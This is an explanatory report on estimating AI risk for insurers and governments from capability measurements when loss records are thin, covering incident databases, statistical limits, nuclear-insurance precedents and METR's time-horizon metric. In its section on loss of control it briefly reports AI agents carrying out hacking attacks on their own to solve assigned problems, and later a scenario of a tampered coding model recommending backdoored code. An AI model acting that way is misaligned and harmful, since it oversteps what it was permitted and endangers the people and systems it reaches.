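# Using capability growth to forecast AI risk when incident data is scarce

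## What the record of AI losses can tell a forecaster

Capability-based risk forecasting uses measurements of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to estimate how much harm they will cause. Insurers, governments and AI developers are interested in it because the usual method, projecting future losses from past ones, works badly for AI. The record of AI losses is short and patchy, and the systems change every few months. How far anyone should rely on capability-based forecasting depends partly on how badly the usual method fails.

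The record of AI losses contains few cases of some risks and none of others. When a firm of accountants wants cover for mistakes by the AI system that drafts its clients' tax returns, an insurance underwriter, who decides which risks to take on and at what price, must estimate how many such mistakes to expect in a year and what they will cost. The underwriter has only a few past cases to work from. A government official may have none. For example, a new model may be able to help a small group attack a power grid, and the official must judge how likely such an attack is in the next few years, although nothing of the kind has ever happened.

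Both of them are asking about risk, which here means the probability of harms of various sizes over a stated period. People often summarize it as the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Risk depends on exposure, meaning how much activity or property, or how many people, the harm could reach. For the accountants, that might be the number of returns the system drafts in a year. Risk may also depend on capability, meaning what an AI system can do when given a task and suitable tools. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and loss data are records of how often harmful events happened and what they cost. Most of the public record on AI consists of incidents without costs.

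The harm can come from accidents, misuse or loss of control. An accident is harm from a system that fails while someone is using it for a legitimate purpose. For example, PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* recounts how Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a discount and a judge made the airline honour it. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system to do damage, such as a fraudster who clones an executive's voice to get a payment released. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The closest public episodes are recent. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Allianz*, the AI developer Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that AI agents had carried out hacking attacks on their own to solve problems that developers had set them. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*,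 collected other alarming disclosures by AI companies. The accountants' insurer is mostly worried about accidents, while the official is worried about misuse and loss of control.

### What is on file

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American policy research institute, reviewed insurers' regulatory filings, incident databases, federal lawsuit records and state laws for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. Hinton (2026) summarizes their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. They examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, of which 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. They also examined 249 lawsuits over generative AI in a separate litigation database, of which 150 (60%) accused developers of infringing intellectual property or training their models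 improperly.

Very little of this helps the underwriter. Excluding deepfakes and misinformation leaves 114 incidents, spread across every other kind of harm and every industry, and excluding suits about training and intellectual property leaves 99 lawsuits. The underwriter wants cases in which a business used AI for ordinary work and the system got something wrong, but Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that such businesses barely appear in the data yet. The lawsuits are also a poor guide to the incidents, because most of the documented harm comes from fakes, while most of the litigation is about how companies built their models.

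In November 2026, Allianz Commercial, the business-insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, published a report on AI losses, announced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). The company is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI. It thinks these cases could easily cost insurers around $100 million, which is a small sum for a global industry. On current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, although it had just climbed from tenth to second in Allianz's annual ranking of business risks.

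Allianz explains the gap by saying that insurers pay for AI losses under other policies without labelling them as AI losses. These policies may cover cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' liability, which protects company leaders against suits over their decisions. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of cases where AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. This explanation is plausible, but Allianz sells cover against these losses and has no count of the hidden ones. Insurers would see few confirmed claims whether most AI losses were hidden or AI losses were still small.

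Part of the difficulty is that "AI loss" stretches a long way. Allianz sorts such losses into four classes:

- direct losses, where a system's wrong output or action is the main cause of harm
- AI-related losses, where AI matters but the loss comes from governance, legal or reputational trouble around it
- AI-accelerated losses, where AI helps an attacker or fraudster
- AI-dependency losses, where something else goes wrong and reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more

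AI-related losses include suits over "AI washing", in which executives overstate what their AI can do, even if no AI system harmed anyone. American investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 by August. This is one of the cleaner series in the record, but it measures what companies told shareholders about AI more than how AI systems behaved.

Even the totals vary by source. *Gallagher Re*, an article on the trade site Captive.com about a report by the reinsurance broker of that name, puts American generative AI lawsuits at more than 700 between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times RAND's figure. Growth rates vary as much. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites litigation data from the specialist insurer Testudo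 Global, in which lawsuits grew 137% from 2024 to 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count of incidents rose from 179 to 307 between 2023 and 2024, and then by 48% to 453 in 2025. Lawsuits and incidents need not rise together, so a forecaster who wants to project "the trend in AI harm" has to choose a series. Two more years of growth would multiply a count by 2.2 at 48% a year, or by 5.6 at 137%.

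### How losses go missing

The AI Incident Database relies on publicly reported events, mostly from the press. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a wrong figure in one client's tax return does not, and the firm that made the mistake has every reason to settle quietly. The 84% share for misinformation and deepfakes therefore partly reflects what journalists notice. This bias can also change over time, since the count can rise or fall with editors' interest in AI stories even when the amount of harm stays the same. As Hinton notes, RAND's researchers caution that the confirmation of incidents in these collections is incomplete.

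Data on dollar losses is even scarcer. Incident counts give the same weight to an embarrassing fake that circulated for an afternoon and a fraud that emptied a company's account. Lawsuits usually include a claim for money, but the amount plaintiffs ask for is a poor guide to what defendants pay, and many settlements are confidential. CSIS wants the federal government to build an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. It considers this the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on, because any pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how severe they are.

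It can also be hard to identify AI as the cause of a loss, because the loss may resemble a familiar kind. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which might apply to each loss. A made-up legal citation can look like professional negligence, a poisoned document in a company's search system like a cyber intrusion, and a synthetic video of an executive like ordinary crime. The paper uses "silent-AI exposure" for an AI loss that falls under a policy whose drafters did not clearly have AI in mind. Insurers may then owe money for risks they never priced (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI loss scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output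 that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), each scenario involves different policies, but AXA XL did not say which. If the insurer cannot say in advance which policy covers an AI loss, its claims staff are unlikely to label the loss consistently afterwards.

A forecaster cannot recover the hidden losses from total crime and cyber claims, because AI can both raise and lower those totals, and the size of each effect can't be worked out from the sum. If AI makes fraud and hacking easier, claims should rise, but AI also helps defenders. LiveNews.co.nz reports that Allianz's claims analysis shows materially lower costs from breaches and business interruption at organisations that use AI-driven detection and prevention tools.

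Claims also arrive late. Someone has to discover the error, work out who is responsible (a question that AI complicates, as EconoFact (2026) notes) and then decide to sue. If this takes two years and the number of harmful events doubles every year, the claims filed in 2026 date from 2024, when there were a quarter as many events. A widespread AI practice can also produce no recorded losses until a "legal shock", which RAND's researchers describe as a court ruling or enforcement action that suddenly makes the practice grounds for claims against many companies at once.

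Changes in policy wording will soon distort the record further. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and CSIS cites reporting that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions. RAND found that the largest group of insurers has so far neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, so their policyholders may be covered but are likely to face a dispute. Excluded losses still happen, but they don't enter the claims data because no insurer pays them. A drop in AI claims in 2027 could therefore result from fewer losses or just from narrower coverage.

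### From past losses to a price

With a good record of past claims, an insurer can price a policy simply. For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 accountancy firms against ordinary human error and receive claims from 200 of them each year. The frequency is 200 divided by 10,000, or 0.02 claims per policy. If the average claim, called the severity, is $40,000, the expected cost is 0.02 times $40,000, or $800 per policy. The insurer then adds its expenses, a margin for bad years and some profit.

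An estimate of claim frequency is more reliable when it is based on more claims. When events are independent, chance alone makes a count of N vary by roughly the square root of N. For 200 claims that is about 14, or 7%, which an insurer can tolerate. To get within 5% of the true frequency nine times out of ten, it would need about 1,080 claims, since (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that covers 90% of a normal distribution. The 22 securities suits of 2026 are far fewer than that, and are consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from 14 to 33 over the same months.

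More claims reduce scatter, but they don't make next year resemble the years in the record, which the calculation also assumes. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, routinely adjust old losses for inflation and other slow trends. This works when the trend is gentle and they know its size. But suppose claims double every year, from 1 to 2 to 4. The three-year average is 2⅓, and next year brings 8, so a premium based on the average collects 29% of what the insurer will pay out. Including earlier years makes the error worse because they had fewer claims. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects traditional actuarial modelling to struggle because the technology changes too fast.

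An underwriter who knew how much AI each client used could easily account for some of the growth, since twice the use might simply bring twice the claims. But carriers usually don't know this. They cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the controls that clients describe exist, and CSIS calls this information gap the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers lack exposure data as well as loss data, so most cannot calculate the ratio of incidents to usage, which would show whether each use is getting riskier.

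Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the worry is overdone. They think existing liability policies already cover a good deal of AI harm without naming it, and that policies that do name it will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Cyber insurance is a fair precedent for underwriters, although CSIS estimates that its market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers can change their prices at every renewal and cap what they will pay; the specialist AI policies now on sale pay at most $25–50 million per client. They can therefore absorb early pricing errors and correct them as claims come in. None of this helps officials, who cannot cap the damage from an attack on the power grid or wait for a few attacks to learn how often they happen.

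### What a clean record rules out

A record with no catastrophes is some evidence that they are not frequent, since people would have noticed if they were happening every month. Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three to estimate how frequent catastrophes could still be after a run of years without one.

Assume that the events are independent and arrive at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

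e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

r ≈ 3/n

If no event has occurred in n years, the 95% upper limit on the annual rate is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. The limit is about one event a year after three years without an event, and about one every ten years after 30.

Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe a year is a weak conclusion, since that rate would mean a 63% chance of at least one in the coming year. Adding earlier decades to the record doesn't strengthen it, because the years before the relevant systems existed provide no evidence about what those systems do.

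Now drop the assumption of a constant rate, and let it double every year. Call the expected number of events in the first clean year x. The second year has 2x and the third 4x, so the expected total over the three years is 7x. The probability of a clean record depends only on this total, so the 95% limit comes where the total reaches 3:

x + 2x + 4x = 7x = 3

x = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

next year = 8x = 24/7 ≈ 3.4

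Three years without a catastrophe allow for up to one event a year if the rate is constant, but up to about 3.4 in the next year if the rate doubles annually. At that rate, a catastrophe within twelve months would be 97% likely. The result is the same whether the rate jumps each January or climbs smoothly, because the next year's expected total is 8/7 of the past three years' total in both cases.

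A longer record makes the contrast starker. If the rate grows by a factor g each year, the general formula for next year's limit is 3 × gⁿ(g − 1)/(gⁿ − 1), which gives these values:

| Clean years so far | Limit for next year, constant rate | Limit, rate grows 50% a year | Limit, rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

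If the rate of losses is constant, thirty years without a loss justify ten times as much confidence as three. But the limit never falls below 3 if the rate keeps doubling, however long the record, because the early years carried so little risk that the absence of losses in them is almost no evidence of safety. Most of the evidence comes from the last year or two.

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. The same clean record is equally compatible with a rate of zero, so an official who announced that 3.4 catastrophes were on the way would have misunderstood the figure, which measures how little the record excludes. The growth rate also has to come from another source, because a record with no catastrophes fits a constant, doubling or falling rate equally well. After only three clean years, the limit for next year is more than three times as high with a doubling rate as with a constant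 one.

The doubling could come from growing use, more capable systems, or both. If each use of an AI system carried the same small chance of disaster and use doubled every year, the limit would be 3.4 even if the systems themselves did not change. If use stayed flat but the systems could do twice as much damage-prone work each year, the limit could also be 3.4. If both grow, the two factors multiply.

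The underwriter can use the rule for a kind of AI error that has never produced a claim, with a further correction for underreporting. If only one error in three would reach the claims file with AI named as the cause, three years without a claim count as one year of full reporting, and the constant-rate limit rises from one event a year to three. The official has a small advantage here because a power grid failure would be recorded, although the near misses before it could easily go unrecorded.

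### When a few events make up most of the loss

The arithmetic so far has counted events as if they were all alike, but some cause much larger losses than others. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when very large losses, though rare, are common enough that a few of them make up most of the total. Losses from earthquakes and wars have heavy tails, while car repair bills do not, because no repair costs ten thousand times the average.

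When losses are heavy-tailed, an estimate of the expected annual loss from a short record can be far too low or far too high. Suppose AI causes 100 small losses a year at $1 million each, and every year there is also a 1-in-50 chance of a single $100 billion loss. The small losses total $0.1 billion a year and the large one adds an expected $2 billion, so 95% of the true expected loss of $2.1 billion a year comes from an event that most forecasters will never have seen. There is a 94% chance (0.98³) that three years pass without it, in which case a forecaster who averages those years gets $0.1 billion a year, which is too low by a factor of 21. Otherwise the large loss happens at least once, and the average is at least $33 billion a year, which is too high by a factor of about 16 or more.

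Less extreme tails cause the same problem. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law, in which the share of losses larger than x million dollars is x^(−1.1). Half of these losses are below $1.9 million, but the mean is $11 million. The average of 20 such losses is usually less than half the true mean, because so small a sample usually doesn't include the rare, very large losses that raise the mean. If the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the average never converges to a fixed value, however many losses the insurer collects.

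The AI record is too thin to fit a curve to, but it shows signs of a heavy tail. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books in its training data. That is 15 times what Allianz expects its tracked cases to cost the whole insurance industry, and at least 30 times the highest limit on the specialist AI policies that CSIS describes. Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet, so one of the largest AI losses on record will barely appear in insurers' claims data. Costs also vary widely within a single type of loss. According to the Allianz announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that gets as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim catches early.

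Shared technology could make extreme losses even larger. Insurance works because losses at different clients are mostly independent and so average out. Leung and colleagues regard the concentration of AI in a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, as the only new insurability problem that AI has created. A fault in one such model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Capping each policy would then protect the underwriter less, since 1,000 clients with limits of $25 million each could together claim up to $25 billion. PYMNTS reports that AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. AIUC has a commercial interest in the subject and is estimating something that has not happened, so the figure is evidence only of the scale that people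 in the trade have in mind.

For other risks with heavy-tailed losses and little or no loss history, insurers set prices by modelling how the harm would unfold instead of averaging recent losses. Insurance Thought Leadership cites a 2026 estimate by the risk-modelling company Verisk that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide, and says such modelling reveals risks far greater than recent losses suggest. For terrorism, the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Hurricane models use inputs such as wind speeds and building types. A model of AI harm needs equivalent inputs, which the record of past losses does not supply.

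## The argument for inferring risk from capability

Measurements of capability are the main candidate for those inputs. Developers and outside testers can make them before a system has harmed anyone, and can repeat them for every new version. The case for using capability as a proxy for risk has five steps:

1. Insurers and governments must make decisions about AI before enough losses have occurred to learn from.
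2. Past losses came from systems that developers have since replaced.
3. Some harms require abilities that testers can look for.
4. Those abilities appear before the harm does.
5. Measurements of capability therefore give earlier evidence about risk than losses do.

### What has to be true for each step

Deciding early is necessary only if waiting would do serious harm and the decision depends on an estimate. Both are true for the official worried about the power grid. The accountants' insurer has more opportunity to learn from its mistakes.

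Past losses are misleading only if new systems fail more or less often than the old ones, or fail in different ways. A new version may not differ in either respect, but the pace of change makes some difference likely. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task coding agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. That is a factor of 8 over a one-year policy and 64 over the two years a claim might take to arrive. A 64-fold increase is the difference between a task that takes a person ten minutes and one that takes nearly eleven hours, and mistakes on the shorter tasks are unlikely to be a good guide to mistakes on the longer ones. Data on the cost of each mistake should go out of date more slowly than data on frequency. A leak of client data costs much the same whether a person or an AI caused it, so Trout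 and colleagues suggest estimating costs from similar claims that did not involve AI.

Testing for an ability helps only if the harm can't happen without it. Such tests suit misuse better than accidents. Someone who wants to use an AI system to break into a power company's network needs one that can find a way in, and testers can check for that ability. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, invented a discount because it was unreliable, not because it had gained a new ability. Trout and colleagues leave inability off their list of the ways AI agents fail, reasoning that companies don't deploy systems that can't do the job. Most of an insurer's ordinary AI losses will come from systems that can do the work but sometimes get it wrong.

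A system cannot cause a harm before it has the ability the harm requires. How much warning this gives depends on how long the gap between ability and harm lasts and whether anyone tests the system during it. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could patch their systems. It based that decision on tests, without any record of losses from such a model. The gap gives less warning when users discover an ability after release, perhaps by giving the system new tools.

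Early evidence about risk can still be poor evidence about its size. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a capability score can only be an input to a risk estimate.

### Three conclusions people draw

Forecasters use the argument to support three different claims:

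- A system that lacks a necessary ability cannot cause the harm.
- A gain in capability means that an old estimate of risk is out of date.
- The size of the gain measures how much the risk has grown.

Ruling out a harm needs the least evidence. If an attack on the grid requires finding unknown flaws in control software, and no available AI system can find them, then AI cannot make that attack possible. This inference doesn't use incident frequencies, so it works even when no losses have been recorded. However, it rules out only one way AI could contribute to an attack on the grid. Skilled people might find the flaws themselves, or an AI system might help by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The inference also has to be checked again when a new model is released.

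The testers must also be sure that the ability is missing, and a few failed attempts don't establish that. By the rule of three, a system that fails all 100 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A gain in capability is also a good reason to distrust an old risk estimate. When a client switches to a model that can handle much longer tasks, its insurer knows that last year's claims came from a different system, probably doing different work. The insurer can widen its range of estimates, give the old claims less weight and test again without knowing whether errors will rise or fall. Because capability is nearly always growing, every estimate is a little out of date. Forecasters therefore have to decide which gains bear on which harms, since a model's better scores in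 chemistry, for example, don't justify changing the price of cover for tax returns.

The claim about size is much harder to support, because the same gain in capability can lower or raise the risk depending on how the system is used. Suppose the accountants' AI system gets one simple tax return in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss is $20 per return. A better model then halves the error rate to one in 200. If the firm keeps giving it simple returns, the expected loss falls to $10. But the firm may now trust it with complicated returns, on which a mistake costs $10,000. Even if the error rate stays at one in 200, the expected loss is then $50 per return, 2.5 times the original figure.

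To estimate how much risk grows from the size of a capability gain, a forecaster needs to know how harm depends on capability, and that relationship must hold as people change how they use the system. None of the five steps provides this. Touzet and colleagues note that capability-based analyses often leave out how attackers behave, what they target and how the ability leads to harm.

### Precedents from war and nuclear power

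Military planners have long had to judge dangers that have not yet caused losses. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer described the threat one state perceives in another as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent, so a rival with no capability poses no threat, however hostile it is. The same reasoning applies when we rule out a harm because a necessary ability is missing. But doubling a rival's capability doubles the threat only if its intent stays the same, and intent is difficult to judge from outside. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states read each other's intentions, suggests that the twentieth century might have gone very differently if British leaders in the 1930s had understood the extent of Nazi Germany's intentions.

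Tracking capability alone also leaves out intent. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* describes a long tradition of equations for the growth of military capability, which usually could not represent the moment when peaceful competition turns into a shooting war. Later modellers tried to include intent by representing it as a relationship between states that ranges from friendship to hostility. Intent matters for AI misuse too, but accidents can happen without hostile intent.

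The nuclear industry is a closer parallel because it had to estimate the rate of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. The study's team listed events that could start a serious accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced each one through a branching tree of what might happen next. They estimated the probability of each branch using failure rates for components such as pumps and valves. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that sequence, and added up the sequences to get the accident rate for the whole reactor. The study estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

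The method tends to produce estimates that are too low. Wood explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that nobody can be sure of having listed every possible accident sequence, and each one left out lowers the total. In March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had an accident that led to $25 million in damage settlements. According to the study's figures, an accident that costly should happen about once in 33,000 reactor-years, but this one came after about 500. If the study had been right, the chance of such an accident that early would have been 1.5%.

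A forecaster who adds up the known routes to an AI catastrophe risks the same bias and has less information to use. Engineers could look up failure rates for the parts they built reactors from, but developers make AI models by fitting them to data. Touzet and colleagues point out that the resulting models have no separate, human-designed components that people could examine one by one.

Nuclear insurers reached their own figures mostly by judgment. Herbert Denenberg, who served as Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, worked out in 1973 what their premiums implied, for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island itself. Wood sets out the calculation. For the highest layers of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year per million dollars. About 42% went on expenses, which left $580 for losses:

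$1,000,000 ÷ $580 ≈ 1,700

At that price, an insurer breaks even if a loss of that size happens once in 1,700 reactor-years. The same method gives about once in 1,060 reactor-years for a loss of $25 million, because insurers charged more for the lower layers. The insurers were therefore too optimistic by a factor of about two, and the safety study by a factor of about 66. The calculation assumes that insurers made no unusual profits and charged nothing extra for bearing an unusual risk. If either assumption is wrong, they thought accidents were rarer than their prices imply.

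Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, uses nuclear power to argue that insurers can price catastrophes with very little data. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, overstates the case when he writes that nuclear pricing was remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s, and that insurers put serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years when the government's figure was one in 20,000. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, inferred the one-in-400 figure from premiums charged in 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By their count, large American reactors of the standard type had then run for 416 reactor-years and had one accident bad enough to put a reactor permanently out of use, so insurers could have reached one in 400 from that record alone.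 Chernick and colleagues also give a range of one in 750 to one in 200, and warn that the premiums and the government's safety study do not cover quite the same events.

Denenberg's figure is better evidence because it predates the accident, but one accident cannot confirm it. A single event in 500 reactor-years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate between about one in 20,000 and one in 90 per reactor-year. That casts serious doubt on a rate of one in 33,000 but does not rule out many others. The insurers had also priced only part of the risk. In 1973 they would sell no more than $95 million of cover per reactor, so the accidents that most worried officials had no market price. The precedent does show that insurers can set a usable price before they have many losses, but it is no evidence for using capability to measure risk, since the insurers did not do that.

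In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares nuclear accidents with cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and finds that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they know they are covering them. Life insurers, who include pandemics in their models, came through COVID-19 fairly well. But business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Capability testing could fail in the same way, because testers mostly look for abilities that people already fear.

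### Whether insurers can use it

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for pricing AI risk without a long loss record. Its lead author, Trout, works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that would benefit if insurers adopted the report's recommendations. More than 30 other people contributed, including some from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

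Trout and colleagues expect actuarial models to lag behind the technology, so they want insurers to test each client's system and use the results as one factor in the premium until better claims data exist. Testers run the system through realistic versions of its job to count how often it fails (performance evaluation) and attack it to find out how badly it can fail (red teaming). The results apply to the client's own set-up and current version, whereas an industry-wide table of past losses would average over very different systems.

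These tests measure how reliable a system is rather than how much it can do. For the accountants, a performance evaluation gives an error rate on tax returns, which is hard to predict from a high score in mathematics. The proposal therefore uses capability growth mainly as a reason to distrust old claims, and sets the price using reliability tests. It also argues that more capable systems are raising the cost of the worst incidents. Its examples range from Air Canada's discount to a solar company's lawsuit against Google over false statements in AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and then to wrongful death suits. This is plausible, but a few prominent cases cannot show how fast costs are rising or how much of the rise is due to capability.

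Some critics doubt that the largest AI losses can be priced at all. In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re illustrated the problem with two urns of 20 marbles, an example adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so the chance of drawing amber is one in 20 and anyone can work out a fair bet. The other is made of frosted glass and could hold anywhere from zero to 20 amber marbles. Any figure a model produces for the frosted urn comes from an assumption. Gen Re puts the failure of an AI model that many companies rely on in this second category.

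Gen Re's solution is to limit the loss in the contract. It imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each paying up to $2 million, which collects $150 million a year in premiums and expects $50 million in ordinary claims. Of the clients, 4,000 use the same AI coding assistant, and someone has tampered with its underlying model so that it recommends code containing a backdoor. If an attacker used the backdoor against all 4,000 at once, the insurer could owe $8 billion. Capping each policy's payout for this kind of event at $100,000 would reduce the maximum to $400 million, and the insurer can calculate both limits without estimating the probability of an attack.

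The insurer still needs a rough probability to decide whether the business is worth having. After ordinary claims, it has $100 million a year left, ignoring expenses. Without the lower limit, it loses money on average if the annual chance of the shared attack exceeds one in 80 ($100 million ÷ $8 billion). With the limit, it loses money on average only if that chance exceeds one in four. Evidence about what attackers can do with current AI systems might well support a judgment that rough, even if it could never settle whether the chance was one in 80 or one in 200. And if the attack required an ability that no attacker had, it could not happen. Gen Re's objection is therefore strongest against using a capability score to set a precise price.

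Another objection is that insurers won't invest in better measurements. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, agree that loss data on AI are scarce and go out of date quickly, but they expect insurers to respond by setting premiums according to a company's size and industry. Proper testing requires money and expertise, and insurers competing for a new market will tend to skip it. Schwarcz and Wolff base this on cyber insurance. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward clients who adopted them, but most insurers sent out long questionnaires and priced mainly on revenue and sector, so clients had little financial reason to improve their security. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that regulators should themselves require audits and tests.

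Trout replied in December 2025 that even crudely priced insurance discourages risky activity. Trout distinguishes how much a company does from how carefully it does it, just as how far someone drives differs from how carefully they drive. A premium based on size and sector rises as a company deploys more AI, so it discourages excessive use even though it doesn't reward caution. Insurers can also refuse to cover clients who lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do when clients don't use multi-factor authentication.

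For the reply to work, insurers must get the overall level of prices about right. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers $3 billion. Their losses then jumped at the start of the 2020s. Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, when a hurried move to remote work gave criminals new openings, while Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to a surge in ransomware that insurers did not know how to predict. On either account, insurers could not have used the previous year's claims to predict the jump.

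Pricing by size and sector also ignores capability. Two similar firms pay the same premium even if one has just moved to a far more powerful model. Insurers who cannot tell which clients are riskier could still track the models' capabilities, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A large capability gain in one provider's models would be a reason to review prices for thousands of clients at once, before any of them had made a claim.

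## Measuring capability growth and projecting it forward

An insurer who wants to review prices whenever a provider's models improve has to know how much the models have improved. An official who wants warning of an attack on the power grid also has to estimate how much better AI models will be in a year or two. Both need a measurement that testers can repeat on each new model. It can track the length of the tasks a model completes, its scores across many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare models), or its skill at one dangerous activity.

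### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they can complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow workers less weight than an ordinary average (for times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half). Where a task has no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation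 and validity of AI time horizons*, and 29% of them relied on such estimates. The AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher a, and b sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the time horizon is 2^(a/b). Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

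METR (2026) recalculated its figures in January and put the time horizon of GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at one hour, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at five hours and 20 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the newest public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models from 2019 to 2025.

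Increasing the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

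### Epoch's index of many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. The best models then all score close to 100%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can continue to track capability after any one benchmark saturates.

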